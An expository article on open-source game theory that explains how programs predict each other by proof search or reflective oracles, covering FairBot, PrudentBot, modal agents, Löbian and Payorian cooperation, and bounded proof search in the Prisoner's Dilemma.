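# Logical crystal-ball modules: predicting other programs by proof search or reflective oracle

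## What the module must report, and why no program can always do it

An open-source game is a game in which each player delegates its choice to a computer program, and every program can read the others' source code before it acts. A program can then base its move on the move its opponent is about to make, which no player in an ordinary game can do. To do this, it needs a prediction module, a component that uses a program's source code to forecast its output. In its simplest form, the module is a function V that takes the source code of a program P and an input x, and returns P(x), the output of P on x. When program X plays against program Y, Y's input is X's source code, so X calls V(Y, X) and uses the answer to choose its move.

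Two designs for V have a worked-out theory. One searches for formal proofs about P's output. The other consults a reflective oracle, an imagined device that answers questions about the probabilities of outputs and sometimes answers at random. Neither design computes V exactly as just defined, because no program can. Any program written to compute V will, on some P, give a wrong answer, stop without answering, or never finish.

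### Origins and names

Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, treated the players of a game as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. He supposed that the players begin by exchanging Gödel numbers, which here are whole numbers that encode the full description of each machine, so each player starts with complete information about how the other works. Binmore reasoned that a rational player should be able to cope with opponents who reason differently from itself, and to exploit those who play badly.

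*Decision Theories*, a 2012 post on the web forum LessWrong, describes a tournament among programs that read each other's code. All the decision theories discussed in the post and its sequels include some sort of "inference module", a separate component for prediction that deduces facts about the opponent or the whole round. In the post's terms, a well-written module returns either a correct answer or "Unknown", a sloppy one can run forever, and a bad one sometimes returns something false.

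The term "logical crystal ball" comes from StrivingForLegibility's January 2024 LessWrong post *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* and is not established. The post uses it for both designs, which come from papers about ten years older. The field is more usually called open source game theory, and LessWrong's page of that name lists the post. Other writers call the module an inference module, a "mathematical intuition module", a proof search or an oracle.

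The 2024 post adds a third argument to the function, a list of acceptable outputs in order of preference. This is necessary because the code sometimes allows more than one correct prediction. Suppose two programs each copy whatever move the module predicts for the other. Both will cooperate if the module predicts cooperation for both, and both will defect if it predicts defection for both, so either forecast would be correct. The module uses the order of preference to choose between them.

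### Three games and two questions

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose separately between cooperating (C) and defecting (D). If both cooperate, each scores 2; if both defect, each scores 1; if only one defects, the defector scores 3 and the other scores 0. Each player therefore scores one more by defecting, whatever the other does. This makes (D, D) the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone, although both would do better at (C, C). The argument treats the other player's move as fixed. That may not hold when the players are programs X and Y with access to each other's source code, because Y's move may depend on what it finds in X. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, build programs that cooperate for this reason. They point out that Binmore, whose setting they use,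 rejected cooperation in this game as irrational.

In Matching Pennies, a game of pure conflict, two players each pick heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the picks agree, and the second wins it if they differ. No pair of definite choices is stable, because the loser would have won by switching. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, each player uses a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over actions, and picks heads with probability 0.5.

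The third game, Newcomb's problem, has a prediction built into its rules. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already examined the agent, and it put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that box. Otherwise it left the opaque box empty. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* classes as "Newcomblike" every problem in which a decision can correlate with outside events that it doesn't physically cause, which includes any case where something in the environment is trying to predict the agent. An open-source Prisoner's Dilemma fits that description because each program tries to predict the other.

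An agent X can ask its module two kinds of question. The plain question is "what does Y output when it faces me?" If Y is a program that always throws rock in Rock, Paper, Scissors, a correct answer lets X win every round by throwing paper, whereas the Nash equilibrium (each throw with probability one third) only breaks even on average. The conditional question is "if I output a, what outcome follows?" To answer it, the module must examine the code of the whole round, including X's own code.

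In Newcomb's problem the two questions lead to different actions. If X asks the plain question, whether the predictor filled the opaque box, then taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the answer. An agent that decides on this basis takes both boxes. An accurate predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. If X asks the conditional question instead, it finds that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, and an agent that decides on that basis takes one.

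The conditional question has a difficulty that the plain question lacks. X is a deterministic program, so it outputs exactly one action, and "if X outputs" any other action supposes something logically impossible. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein call such conditionals "counterpossibles"; they are also called "logical counterfactuals". In ordinary logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, whatever B is. *Decision Theories* illustrates the danger with a one-player game that pays $1 for output a and $10 for output b. If X outputs a, then "if X outputs b, the payoff is 0" is true. A module could correctly report this, and X, comparing $1 with nothing, would output a. Answers to the conditional question therefore need a stricter standard than truth, which is enough for the plain question.

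Some authors therefore have the module estimate probabilities. In an example from *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an AI must decide whether to hand over $100, and its mathematical intuition module estimates whether choosing the output "give $100" makes it more probable that a predictor's code outputs the same thing. The example assumes that the module can do this, and how it would do so is a separate problem.

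### Running the other program

The obvious way to compute V(P, x) is to run P on x and wait. This works if P always throws rock, but fails if P predicts its opponent the same way. If X and Y both use this method, X simulates Y on X's source code. The simulated Y then simulates X on Y's source code, that X simulates another Y, and so on. Each level waits for the one below it, so none ever returns a move.

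Binmore recognized this obstacle. A universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine from its description, can predict an opponent by running it. But it cannot, in his words, "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". He concluded that perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal.

A time limit stops the regress without producing a forecast. Suppose X and Y each simulate the other for at most N steps. X's simulation of Y completes only if Y finishes within N steps. But Y spends N steps simulating X unless X finishes first, and X cannot finish first if it is waiting for Y. Both simulations therefore run out of time. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer still study programs that simulate their opponents, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, and consider it an advantage that such programs treat opponents the same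 way if they behave the same way.

### A program that does the opposite

A diagonal argument, like the one Turing used for the halting problem, shows that every method fails in at least one case, not only the crude method that leads to the regress.

Let V be any program that takes a program and an input. Let K be a program that, on input x, computes V(K, x), then outputs 0 if the answer is 1 and outputs 1 if the answer is anything else. K needs its own source code to do this, and Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that such a program can be written. The technique is called quining, and it also lets two programs contain each other's code. If V(K, x) is 1, K outputs 0, so V was wrong. If V(K, x) is 0, K outputs 1, so V was wrong. If V runs forever on this question, so does K, and X gets no answer. If V returns "Unknown", K outputs 1. V has then made no mistake, but it has failed to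 report a definite output that anyone who knows V's answer can work out.

The argument applies regardless of how V works or how much time and memory it has, but it doesn't show that prediction usually fails. V may be right about an enormous range of programs. The exceptions may not all be contrived like K, though. *Decision Theories* points out that two programs which each try to deduce the other's output may end up in this situation without anyone having planned it. The clearest case is Matching Pennies, where the second player, like K, tries to do the opposite of what is predicted, but does so to win a dollar. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) suppose that both players are deterministic programs and that both predict correctly. If the first player picks heads, the second foresees it and picks tails, but the first foresees that too and picks tails, which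 is a contradiction. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction.

Philosophers know the same argument in a physical form. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a green and a red light that flashes red when fed the prediction "green", and green when fed "red". Such a box is easy to build, even in a deterministic universe, though Laplace claimed in 1814 that an intelligence with full knowledge of the present state of such a universe could predict everything in it. The puzzle goes back to Popper and to a 1965 paper by Michael Scriven, which Binmore (1988) cites in the second part of *Modeling Rational Players*. Ismael observes that more computing power doesn't help a predictor that has to reveal its prediction to the box.

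Ismael answers that the intelligence can't exist inside the universe it predicts. Deriving the future requires knowing the *total* state of the world, including that nothing has been left out, and no part of the world can have that information. This is a good answer for physics, but it doesn't carry over to programs, where the limit is purely logical. A program's total state is its source code and input, and the module has both. Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help either, because K can run V for itself.

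If the problem is that K can run V, one might give V an oracle that K lacks. Quanta Magazine's *Why Computer Scientists Consult Oracles* (2025) describes oracles as hypothetical devices that answer a specific type of question instantly and correctly. A halting oracle determines whether any ordinary program ever stops, which is enough for V to predict every ordinary program. To find out whether P(x) is 1, V constructs a second program that runs P on x, stops if the result is 1 and otherwise loops forever, then queries the oracle about whether this second program stops. The contrary program is no longer a problem, since an ordinary program has no oracle and cannot compute V's answer.

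This works only while the predicted program has no oracle of its own. If K has the same halting oracle, it can again compute the module's answer and do the opposite, so the same four cases apply. The oracle covers only ordinary programs, and K is no longer one. A stronger oracle that covers programs with halting oracles would let the module predict this K, but the module would then fail on a version of K that consults the stronger oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues make the same point about games, where two equal players either both have the oracle or both lack it, and either way they cannot in general predict each other.

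### What a formal system can prove about programs and about itself

A module that returns "Unknown" on K avoids the contradiction, as long as its definite answers are always right. Formal proof is the natural way to ensure this. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules in which a machine can check proofs line by line. The main example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe zero, the step from one number to the next, addition, multiplication and induction. PA can prove that 2 + 2 = 4 in a few lines. Gödel numbers also let PA express statements about programs, such as "Y outputs C on input X". If Y does stop with output C, PA proves it, because the run is a finite calculation that a proof can reproduce.

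A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if it proves only true statements. Soundness is the stronger property, and a module that reports only what a sound system proves is never wrong. Consistency does not guarantee this. For example, suppose we add the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA. Assuming that PA is sound, this axiom is false, so the enlarged system is unsound. But it is still consistent, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA cannot prove its own consistency.

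Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent formal system that includes PA proves its own consistency. Adding "PA is inconsistent" to PA therefore produces no contradiction, because a contradiction would mean that PA proves its own consistency. We can instead add the consistency statement as an axiom. PA+1 is PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 is PA+1 with the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.

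Barasz and colleagues use a very simple agent to show what the extra axiom adds. DefectBot defects against everybody, and PA proves that it does. But PA does not prove the statement "PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates". An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that even one statement has no proof in PA would prove PA consistent, which PA cannot do. PA+1 does prove the statement, because it has the axiom that PA is consistent, and a consistent system that proves DefectBot defects cannot also prove that it cooperates. This difference matters when the program being predicted runs its own proof search. Working out what that program does when its search fails requires first proving that the search fails, and PA can never prove this about an unlimited search through PA's own proofs.

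The remaining tool is Löb's theorem. Write □φ for "φ is provable in the system S", where S is PA or any formal system that includes it. The theorem states:

If S proves □φ → φ, then S proves φ.

The premise means "if S proves φ, then φ is true". By Löb's theorem, even a sound system S proves this only for those φ that it proves anyway. When φ is "0 = 1", the premise amounts to the consistency of S, so Gödel's second theorem is a special case. For a more surprising example, take a sentence H that means "S proves H". It isn't obvious whether H is true, but S proves □H → H by the definition of H, so by Löb's theorem S proves H.

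The proof uses a sentence ψ that means "if S proves ψ, then φ". The diagonal lemma, a standard construction, supplies a ψ for which S proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). The proof also uses three facts about provability: if S proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable; S proves that the consequences of provable statements are provable; and S proves □ψ → □□ψ.

1. S proves ψ → (□ψ → φ). By the first two facts, S proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
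2. S proves □ψ → □□ψ, so the previous line shortens to □ψ → □φ.
3. By the premise S proves □φ → φ, and therefore □ψ → φ.
4. The last formula is what ψ says. So S proves ψ.
5. Since S proves ψ, S proves □ψ, and with step 3 it proves φ.

The theorem implies that an agent reasoning in PA cannot assure itself in general that whatever its PA-based module reports is true. It also helps the module's designer, because if PA proves that a forecast is true if provable, then PA proves the forecast itself. This is why FairBot, an agent that cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will, cooperates with copies of itself.

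### Ways round the contradiction

The proof-based module gives no forecast when it finds no proof. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* gives the example of ContrarianBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates, defects if there is one and cooperates if there is none. When it plays a copy of itself, with an unlimited search through the proofs of PA, it cooperates exactly when PA does not prove that it cooperates. If PA did prove that it cooperates, it would defect, and PA would have proved a false statement, which is impossible because PA is sound. So there is no proof, and ContrarianBot cooperates. The forecast "it cooperates" would be correct, but the module cannot give it because PA does not prove it.

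A module that searches the proofs of PA+1 can predict a ContrarianBot that searches those of PA, because the reasoning of the last paragraph can be carried out as a proof in PA+1. If PA proved φ, PA would also prove that it proves φ, from which "not φ" follows, and PA would be inconsistent. PA+1 has an axiom that rules this out, so it proves that PA does not prove φ, and hence proves φ. As with the halting oracle, the advantage is one-sided, and this module cannot predict a ContrarianBot that searches the proofs of PA+1. The approach suits a predictor with more deductive power than the program it predicts, but it leaves open what happens when the two have equal power.

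If the module randomises its answers, it has to report the probabilities of outputs instead of the outputs themselves. If K receives the answers 0 and 1 with equal probability, it outputs each of them half the time. "K outputs 1 with probability one half" is then a correct description of K, even though K consults the module that gives it. Reflective oracles work on this principle. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025), they let algorithms make predictions about their own behaviour, which diagonal arguments would normally rule out. The module always answers, even about programs as powerful as itself, but it can't predict the output of any single run of a program like K.

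## Predicting the other player by searching for proofs

A proof-based prediction module works through the proofs of a formal system one by one. When X uses the module to predict what Y will output against X, the module returns "C" if it finds a proof that Y cooperates and "D" if it finds a proof that Y defects. If neither proof exists, it returns nothing. The theory is simplest when the search has no limit, but an ordinary program would never finish an unlimited search if there were no proof to find. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues therefore let their agents consult an oracle that determines whether a statement has a proof. They regard this as a simplification, because agents with a large enough limit on proof length can do the same things.

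X also needs a rule for the case in which the module returns nothing. The proof-searching agents below all defect in that case.

### FairBot

The simplest agents make no predictions. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. CliqueBot cooperates only if the opponent's source code is identical to its own. Barasz and colleagues trace CliqueBot to McAfee in the 1980s and, independently, to Howard (1988). CliqueBot is what they call *unexploitable*, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Its weakness is that it requires an exact copy. Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, as LaVictoire and colleagues note, so the two original CliqueBots would defect against each other.

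FairBot replaces the comparison of code with a prediction. Given the source code of an opponent X, it does the following:

1. Search for a proof in PA that X cooperates with FairBot.
2. If there is one, cooperate.
3. If there is none, defect.

The idea goes back to a 2010 LessWrong post by Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it). FairBot's code has to refer to itself, which quining makes possible. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, because PA proves in a few lines that CooperateBot cooperates with everybody. It defects against DefectBot, because a sound system can't prove the false statement that DefectBot cooperates.

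FairBot is unexploitable for the same reason. It cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent does, and what PA proves is true. This argument requires the proof system to be sound, not just consistent. For example, a FairBot could use PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", which is a consistent but unsound system. If its opponent cooperates only when PA proves 0 = 1, the opponent defects, because PA does not prove 0 = 1. But the added axiom implies that PA does prove it, so the unsound system proves that the opponent cooperates, and this FairBot cooperates with a defector.

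### Why two FairBots cooperate

When FairBot plays against FairBot, each one's move depends on what PA proves about the other's. If they simulated each other instead, neither would ever return a move. Barasz and colleagues give a short proof, which they credit to Slepnev, that both cooperate. The proof uses two FairBots with different source code, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂, so the result does not require them to be copies.

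Let A be the statement "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the statement "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁".

1. PA proves □B → A and □A → B. This is just the definition of the two agents, which PA can read off their code.
2. So PA proves (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of both statements together contains a proof of each.
4. Lines 2 and 3 give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
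5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

Since PA proves B, FairBot₁'s search succeeds and it cooperates. FairBot₂ cooperates because PA proves A. This is known as Löbian cooperation.

The result is surprising because mutual defection looks just as consistent. If neither proof existed, both searches would fail and both agents would defect, as their rules require. The two outcomes differ because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. A proof that one agent cooperates can be extended to a proof that the other does, and the argument from Löb's theorem relies on this link. No similar argument works for defection, because FairBot₁ defects only when PA has no proof of B. A proof in PA that FairBot₁ defects would therefore amount to a proof that PA fails to prove something, and PA has no such proofs.

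We can check this explanation by reversing the rule, so that each agent defects if PA proves that the other defects, and cooperates otherwise. The five lines above still hold with A and B now standing for "defects", so both agents defect. Two agents of this kind end up making whichever move requires a proof, rather than the default.

The two FairBots can use different formal systems, as long as everything provable in PA is also provable in both. Line 5 gives a proof in PA, so each search will find it. Barasz and colleagues point out that the systems may contradict each other. For example, a FairBot that uses PA with the axiom "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with a FairBot that uses PA+1.

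### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and scores 2, although it could score 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues argue that this is not a virtue. They give a facetious example in which a person with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, but almost certainly won't. This has the form of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus is CooperateBot, but nobody would infect their friends in return for the virus not mutating. The serious point is that nothing in the world marks which things are agents, and many things that never respond to predictions could count as CooperateBots. In announcing the paper, Barasz and colleagues add that if the player cares about the opponent's welfare and so prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting it, the game is no longer a true Prisoner's Dilemma.

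PrudentBot is their improvement. It cooperates with X if both of these hold, and otherwise defects:

1. PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

The first condition makes PrudentBot unexploitable, exactly as with FairBot. The second excludes opponents that cooperate no matter what they face.

PrudentBot has to run its second search in PA+1 to cooperate with FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it fails to find a proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires proving that no such proof exists, which PA+1 can do and PA cannot. If PrudentBot ran its second search in PA, it would find nothing and would defect against FairBot. It would also defect against its own copies, since PrudentBot also defects against DefectBot because a search fails.

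When the second condition uses PA+1, it holds for FairBot, and PA can verify this because the proof in PA+1 is finite. PA therefore proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot if and only if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot. FairBot follows the same rule, so the five-line proof applies again and both cooperate. The same reasoning shows that PrudentBot cooperates with itself.

To cooperate with its copies, PrudentBot needs a stronger system in its second search than in its first. If both searches used PA+1, proving that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot would require proving that PA+1 has no proof of DefectBot's cooperation. That takes PA+2, so PrudentBot would again defect against its copies. Barasz and colleagues note that using a much stronger system in the second search lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without making it less safe.

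### Modal agents and the chain of worlds

Arguments like these become hard to follow when the agents grow more complicated, but for a large class of agents there is a mechanical way to find the result. Write X(Y) for the statement "X cooperates with Y", and abbreviate the agents' names to CB, DB, FB and PB. Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, so that ¬□⊥ means "PA is consistent". The definitions of FairBot and PrudentBot are then:

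FB(X) ↔ □X(FB)

PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB))

The last box in PrudentBot's formula represents the search in PA+1, because PA+1 proves a statement exactly when PA proves that the statement follows from PA's consistency.

Barasz and colleagues call an agent *modal* if a formula of this kind determines its move against every opponent. The formula may mention the opponent's move against the agent itself and the opponent's moves against a fixed list of simpler modal agents, but each mention must be inside a box. An agent has rank 0 if its list is empty. Otherwise, its rank is one more than the highest rank on the list. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot have rank 0, and PrudentBot has rank 1 because it mentions DefectBot. CliqueBot is not modal because it defects against a reworded copy of itself, whereas a modal agent treats two opponents alike if PA proves that they always behave alike.

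We can compute a match between two modal agents using a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each world assigns "true" or "false" to every statement about the match, and □φ is true in a world if φ is true in every lower world. World 0 has no lower worlds, so every statement that begins with a box is true there, including □⊥. World 0 therefore represents arithmetic as it would look if PA were inconsistent. In world 1, □⊥ is false, because ⊥ is false in world 0, but □□⊥ is true. PA is therefore consistent in world 1 and PA+1 is not. Each further world adds one more consistent system.

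Because every mention of a move stands inside a box, the moves in any world depend only on the moves in lower worlds. Working up from the bottom of the chain therefore determines every move uniquely. After finitely many worlds the moves stop changing. The move an agent settles on is the one it actually makes, since PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on are all consistent if PA is sound. PA proves the statements that are true in every world of the chain, and PA+n proves those that are true from world n upwards.

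FairBot against DefectBot is the simplest case. DefectBot defects in every world. FairBot cooperates in world 0, because every boxed statement is true there, including □DB(FB). It defects in world 1, because DefectBot defects in world 0, and it defects in every later world for the same reason. So FairBot really defects. PA does not prove this, because FairBot cooperates in world 0, but PA+1 does.

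PrudentBot against CooperateBot takes one world longer. CooperateBot cooperates everywhere, so PrudentBot's first condition is always true and everything depends on the second.

| World | "If PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot" | PrudentBot's second condition (the same statement inside a box) | PrudentBot's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true, because PA is inconsistent here | true, because there are no lower worlds | C |
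| 1 | false | true, because the statement holds in world 0 | C |
| 2 | false | false, because the statement fails in world 1 | D |
| 3 and up | false | false | D |

PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot, and proving this requires PA+2. When two FairBots meet, both cooperate in world 0, so both cooperate in world 1, and likewise in every later world. Here Löb's theorem takes the form of ordinary induction up the chain of worlds.

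The same procedure gives the results for all four agents. The row agent's move comes first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D |
| **DefectBot** | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| **FairBot** | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| **PrudentBot** | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

If one player submits FairBot and the other submits PrudentBot, they are in Nash equilibrium. Each faces an unexploitable agent, so neither can score 3, and each already scores 2. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* notes that this pair is a strong Nash equilibrium, meaning the players could not both gain by switching together. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong Nash equilibrium, because both players would gain by switching together from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

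The logic behind the chain is Gödel–Löb provability logic, or GL, which adds the box to ordinary propositional logic. *A primer on provability logic* explains that a program can always decide whether GL proves a formula. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so the known methods can become very slow on long formulas, but the formulas for these agents are short. Barasz and coauthor Herreshoff wrote a program that computes matches, which helped them find new agents as well as check results. According to Barasz and colleagues, their best agent before the program existed was Masquerade, which did almost everything they wanted but failed to cooperate with the original FairBot. They found PrudentBot only after they had the program.

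### No modal agent is best

A modal agent of rank 0 considers only how the opponent treats the agent itself. This would be preferable to PrudentBot's test against DefectBot, which looks arbitrary, but Barasz and colleagues prove that any rank-0 agent that achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot. Such an agent therefore can't replace PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot.

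The formula of a rank-0 agent X has one input, the statement that the opponent cooperates with X. When the opponent is CooperateBot, PA proves this input. When the opponent is FairBot, the input is equivalent to □X(FB), the statement that PA proves X cooperates with FairBot. If PA proves X(FB), it also proves □X(FB), so PA proves the input in both cases. X's formula then gives the same result for both opponents, and X cooperates with both. An agent can tell the two apart only with information about how they treat some other agent.

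No modal agent can do at least as well as every other against all opponents, because an opponent can reward or punish any difference in behaviour. The paper's example is TrollBot, which cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot scores 2 against TrollBot. FairBot and PrudentBot both defect against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against them and they score 1. PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against all four agents in the table, but a variant of TrollBot that tests X against CooperateBot would favour FairBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that if two modal agents play differently against at least one modal agent, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

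JustBot and WaitFairBot pose problems even for a weaker standard of optimality that sets aside TrollBot's punishments. This standard only requires an agent to make the right move in each match, given how that particular opponent responds to it.

JustBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*. How X treats JustBot makes no difference to JustBot's move, so X does best by cooperating with FairBot and defecting against JustBot. A non-modal program can do this by recognising FairBot's source code. But PA proves that JustBot and FairBot make the same move against every opponent, so every modal agent has to treat them alike.

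WaitFairBot is a family of agents, one for each whole number K. The K-th member cooperates with X if PA+K is consistent and PA+K proves that X cooperates with this WaitFairBot. PA+K is consistent, but on the chain of worlds the consistency condition fails in every world from 0 to K, so WaitFairBot defects against everybody in those worlds, just as DefectBot does. Now let X be any modal agent that defects against DefectBot, and choose K so large that X has settled on defecting against DefectBot before world K. WaitFairBot and DefectBot act identically up to world K, so X also defects against WaitFairBot in world K. WaitFairBot cooperates in a higher world only if X has cooperated with it in every world from K up to that one, so it never cooperates with X.

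CooperateBot gets WaitFairBot to cooperate for every K, but it also cooperates with DefectBot. Any fixed modal agent checks only finitely many levels of the hierarchy PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on, and two opponents can agree on all of those levels but differ above them. Two WaitFairBots with the same K defect against each other because both defect in world K.

Barasz and colleagues still consider PrudentBot "good enough" for the modal agents one might expect to meet. They argue that some opponents will ignore predictions and others will respond to them sensibly, but that TrollBot and JustBot are unlikely to arise naturally. This is plausible for those two, which are deliberate constructions. It is less reassuring about WaitFairBot, because an opponent can reason more deeply than one's own program without having been designed to defeat it. Barasz and colleagues do not claim to have shown that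 every definition of optimality fails, and they list finding a good one as an open problem.

### What a failed search means

FairBot defects when its module finds no proof in PA that the opponent will cooperate, but a failed search is not a prediction that the opponent will defect. For example, a program that cooperates if and only if PA is consistent does cooperate with FairBot. FairBot still defects against it because PA cannot prove that it cooperates.

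The chain also shows why PA never proves that a search through its own proofs fails. Such a statement is the negation of a boxed statement, so it is false in world 0, and PA proves only what is true in every world. A module based on PA therefore returns nothing when asked what FairBot does against DefectBot, even though anyone who trusts PA can see that FairBot defects.

This makes PrudentBot sensitive to details that should not matter. *Is there only one FairBot?* asks whether FairBot is the only unexploitable rank-0 agent that cooperates with itself. A reply shows that it is if the agent's formula has no box inside another box. The reply also gives a counterexample with nested boxes, an agent that cooperates with X when PA proves that PA proves that X cooperates. This agent is unexploitable if PA is sound, and it cooperates with itself by Löb's theorem. PrudentBot still defects against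 it, because the agent cooperates with DefectBot in worlds 0 and 1 and defects only from world 2 onward. Proving that it defects therefore requires PA+2, and PrudentBot searches only PA+1. A FairBot that searches PA+1 instead of PA also loses PrudentBot's cooperation, even though PA+1 is stronger than PA and still sound.

*Comparing Payor & Löb* makes the same complaint about Löbian cooperation in general. Someone who is confident that both PA and PA+1 are sound should hardly care which of them an agent uses, but the choice can decide whether two agents cooperate. As the earlier proof shows, two FairBots avoid this problem because they need only a common core of provable statements. The problem does affect PrudentBot, which has to prove that another agent's search fails.

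In the discussion under the announcement of the paper by Barasz and colleagues, one commenter suggested cooperating with very long programs when the proof search fails, because proofs about complicated opponents are harder to find. The replies objected that this rewards obfuscation, since a defector could make its code too tangled to prove anything about, then score 3 points against every program that cooperates by default.

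Another commenter worried that defecting by default means defecting against anyone sufficiently smarter than oneself. The reply was that a sophisticated opponent can still respond predictably to the particular agent it is playing. For example, a variant of FairBot looks for proofs of its opponent's cooperation and of its defection in stronger and stronger systems, up to some high limit, and acts on the first one it finds. No low system determines what this variant does against every opponent. But against FairBot or PrudentBot it finds its proof at a low level, so they can predict its move and cooperate. Defecting by default therefore penalises only opponents whose response to the particular agent they are playing is unprovable.

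### Payor's lemma

Löb's theorem requires a specially constructed sentence that refers to its own provability. In 2023 Andrew Critch published a shorter route to the same kind of cooperation in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. It rests on a lemma by James Payor:

If S proves □(□x → x) → x, then S proves x.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* reads x as "everyone in the group cooperates". The statement □x → x then means that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that if there is a proof that it will cooperate, it does cooperate. The premise of the lemma means that the group cooperates if there is a proof that it is trustworthy. The proof has six lines:

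1. S proves x → (□x → x), which is true whatever x is.
2. So S proves □x → □(□x → x), because S proves that the consequences of provable statements are provable.
3. By the premise, S proves □(□x → x) → x.
4. Lines 2 and 3 give □x → x.
5. Since S proves line 4, it also proves that line 4 is provable: □(□x → x).
6. Lines 3 and 5 give x.

The only self-referential sentence in the proof is x. The proof uses two of the three facts about provability that Löb's theorem relies on, and does not use the third, □ψ → □□ψ. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for an argument that proves Löb's theorem first.

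He applies the lemma to groups. Suppose three agents each have their own proof system that extends PA, and E is the statement that all three cooperate. A statement counts as proved by the group if all three systems prove it. Each agent cooperates if its own system proves "if the group proves E, then E". Together, the three rules give the premise of Payor's lemma with E in place of x, so E is provable and all three cooperate. Löb's theorem also gives cooperation in groups, but the proof then has to track what the first agent proves about the second agent's proofs about the third, and so on.

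For two players, the corresponding agent P cooperates with an opponent if PA proves "if PA proves that P cooperates, then the opponent cooperates". *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* presents this as a new kind of FairBot. The post uses worlds like those above, and its argument needs to go only two worlds deep to show that two such agents cooperate, compared with four to show it for the original FairBots through Löb's theorem.

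Payor's lemma gives an easier proof, but in provability logic P is the same agent as FairBot. As long as the opponent has cooperated in every lower world, P's condition holds and P cooperates, as FairBot does. In the first world where the opponent defects, "PA proves that P cooperates" is true because P has cooperated in every lower world, but "the opponent cooperates" is false. The condition therefore fails in every higher world, and P defects there, as FairBot does. *Is there only one FairBot?* lists Payor's condition among the equivalent definitions of FairBot.

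It also doesn't remove the need for PA+1. In the comments on the Kripke-frames post, its author proposed a PrudentBot that mentions no third party. It cooperates if PA proves two conditionals: if there is a proof that PrudentBot cooperates, the opponent cooperates, and if there is a proof that PrudentBot defects, the opponent defects. The author later found that this PrudentBot seems unable to cooperate with FairBot, and working through the chain confirms this. Everything is "provable" in world 0, including PrudentBot's defection, but FairBot cooperates there. The second conditional is therefore false in world 0, so PA does not prove it and this PrudentBot defects.

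Payor's lemma may be more useful when beliefs are probabilistic. In provability logic, Löb's theorem makes □(□x → x) equivalent to □x, so a system that can prove "if x is provable, then x is true" can already prove x. *Comparing Payor & Löb* points out that no analogous result can hold for probabilities, because a person can be almost certain that their estimate of x is accurate while giving x a very low probability. Payor's lemma looks easier to adapt to that setting because its proof does not use Löb's theorem, but the post does not give a working decision procedure.

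## Proof search with a limited budget, and simulation as its rival

The FairBot of the last section searches every proof in PA, which no real program can do, but a real program can search all proofs up to some length k and then stop. The module then always finishes, but it misses any fact whose shortest proof is longer than k. FairBots cooperate because of a proof about each other's proof searches, and it isn't obvious that bounded searches would find it.

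FairBot(k) checks all proofs of at most k characters, cooperates if one of them proves that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, showed that two copies of FairBot(k) cooperate with each other if k is large enough. He measures proof length in characters because a three-line proof could have a first line too long for any computer to store.

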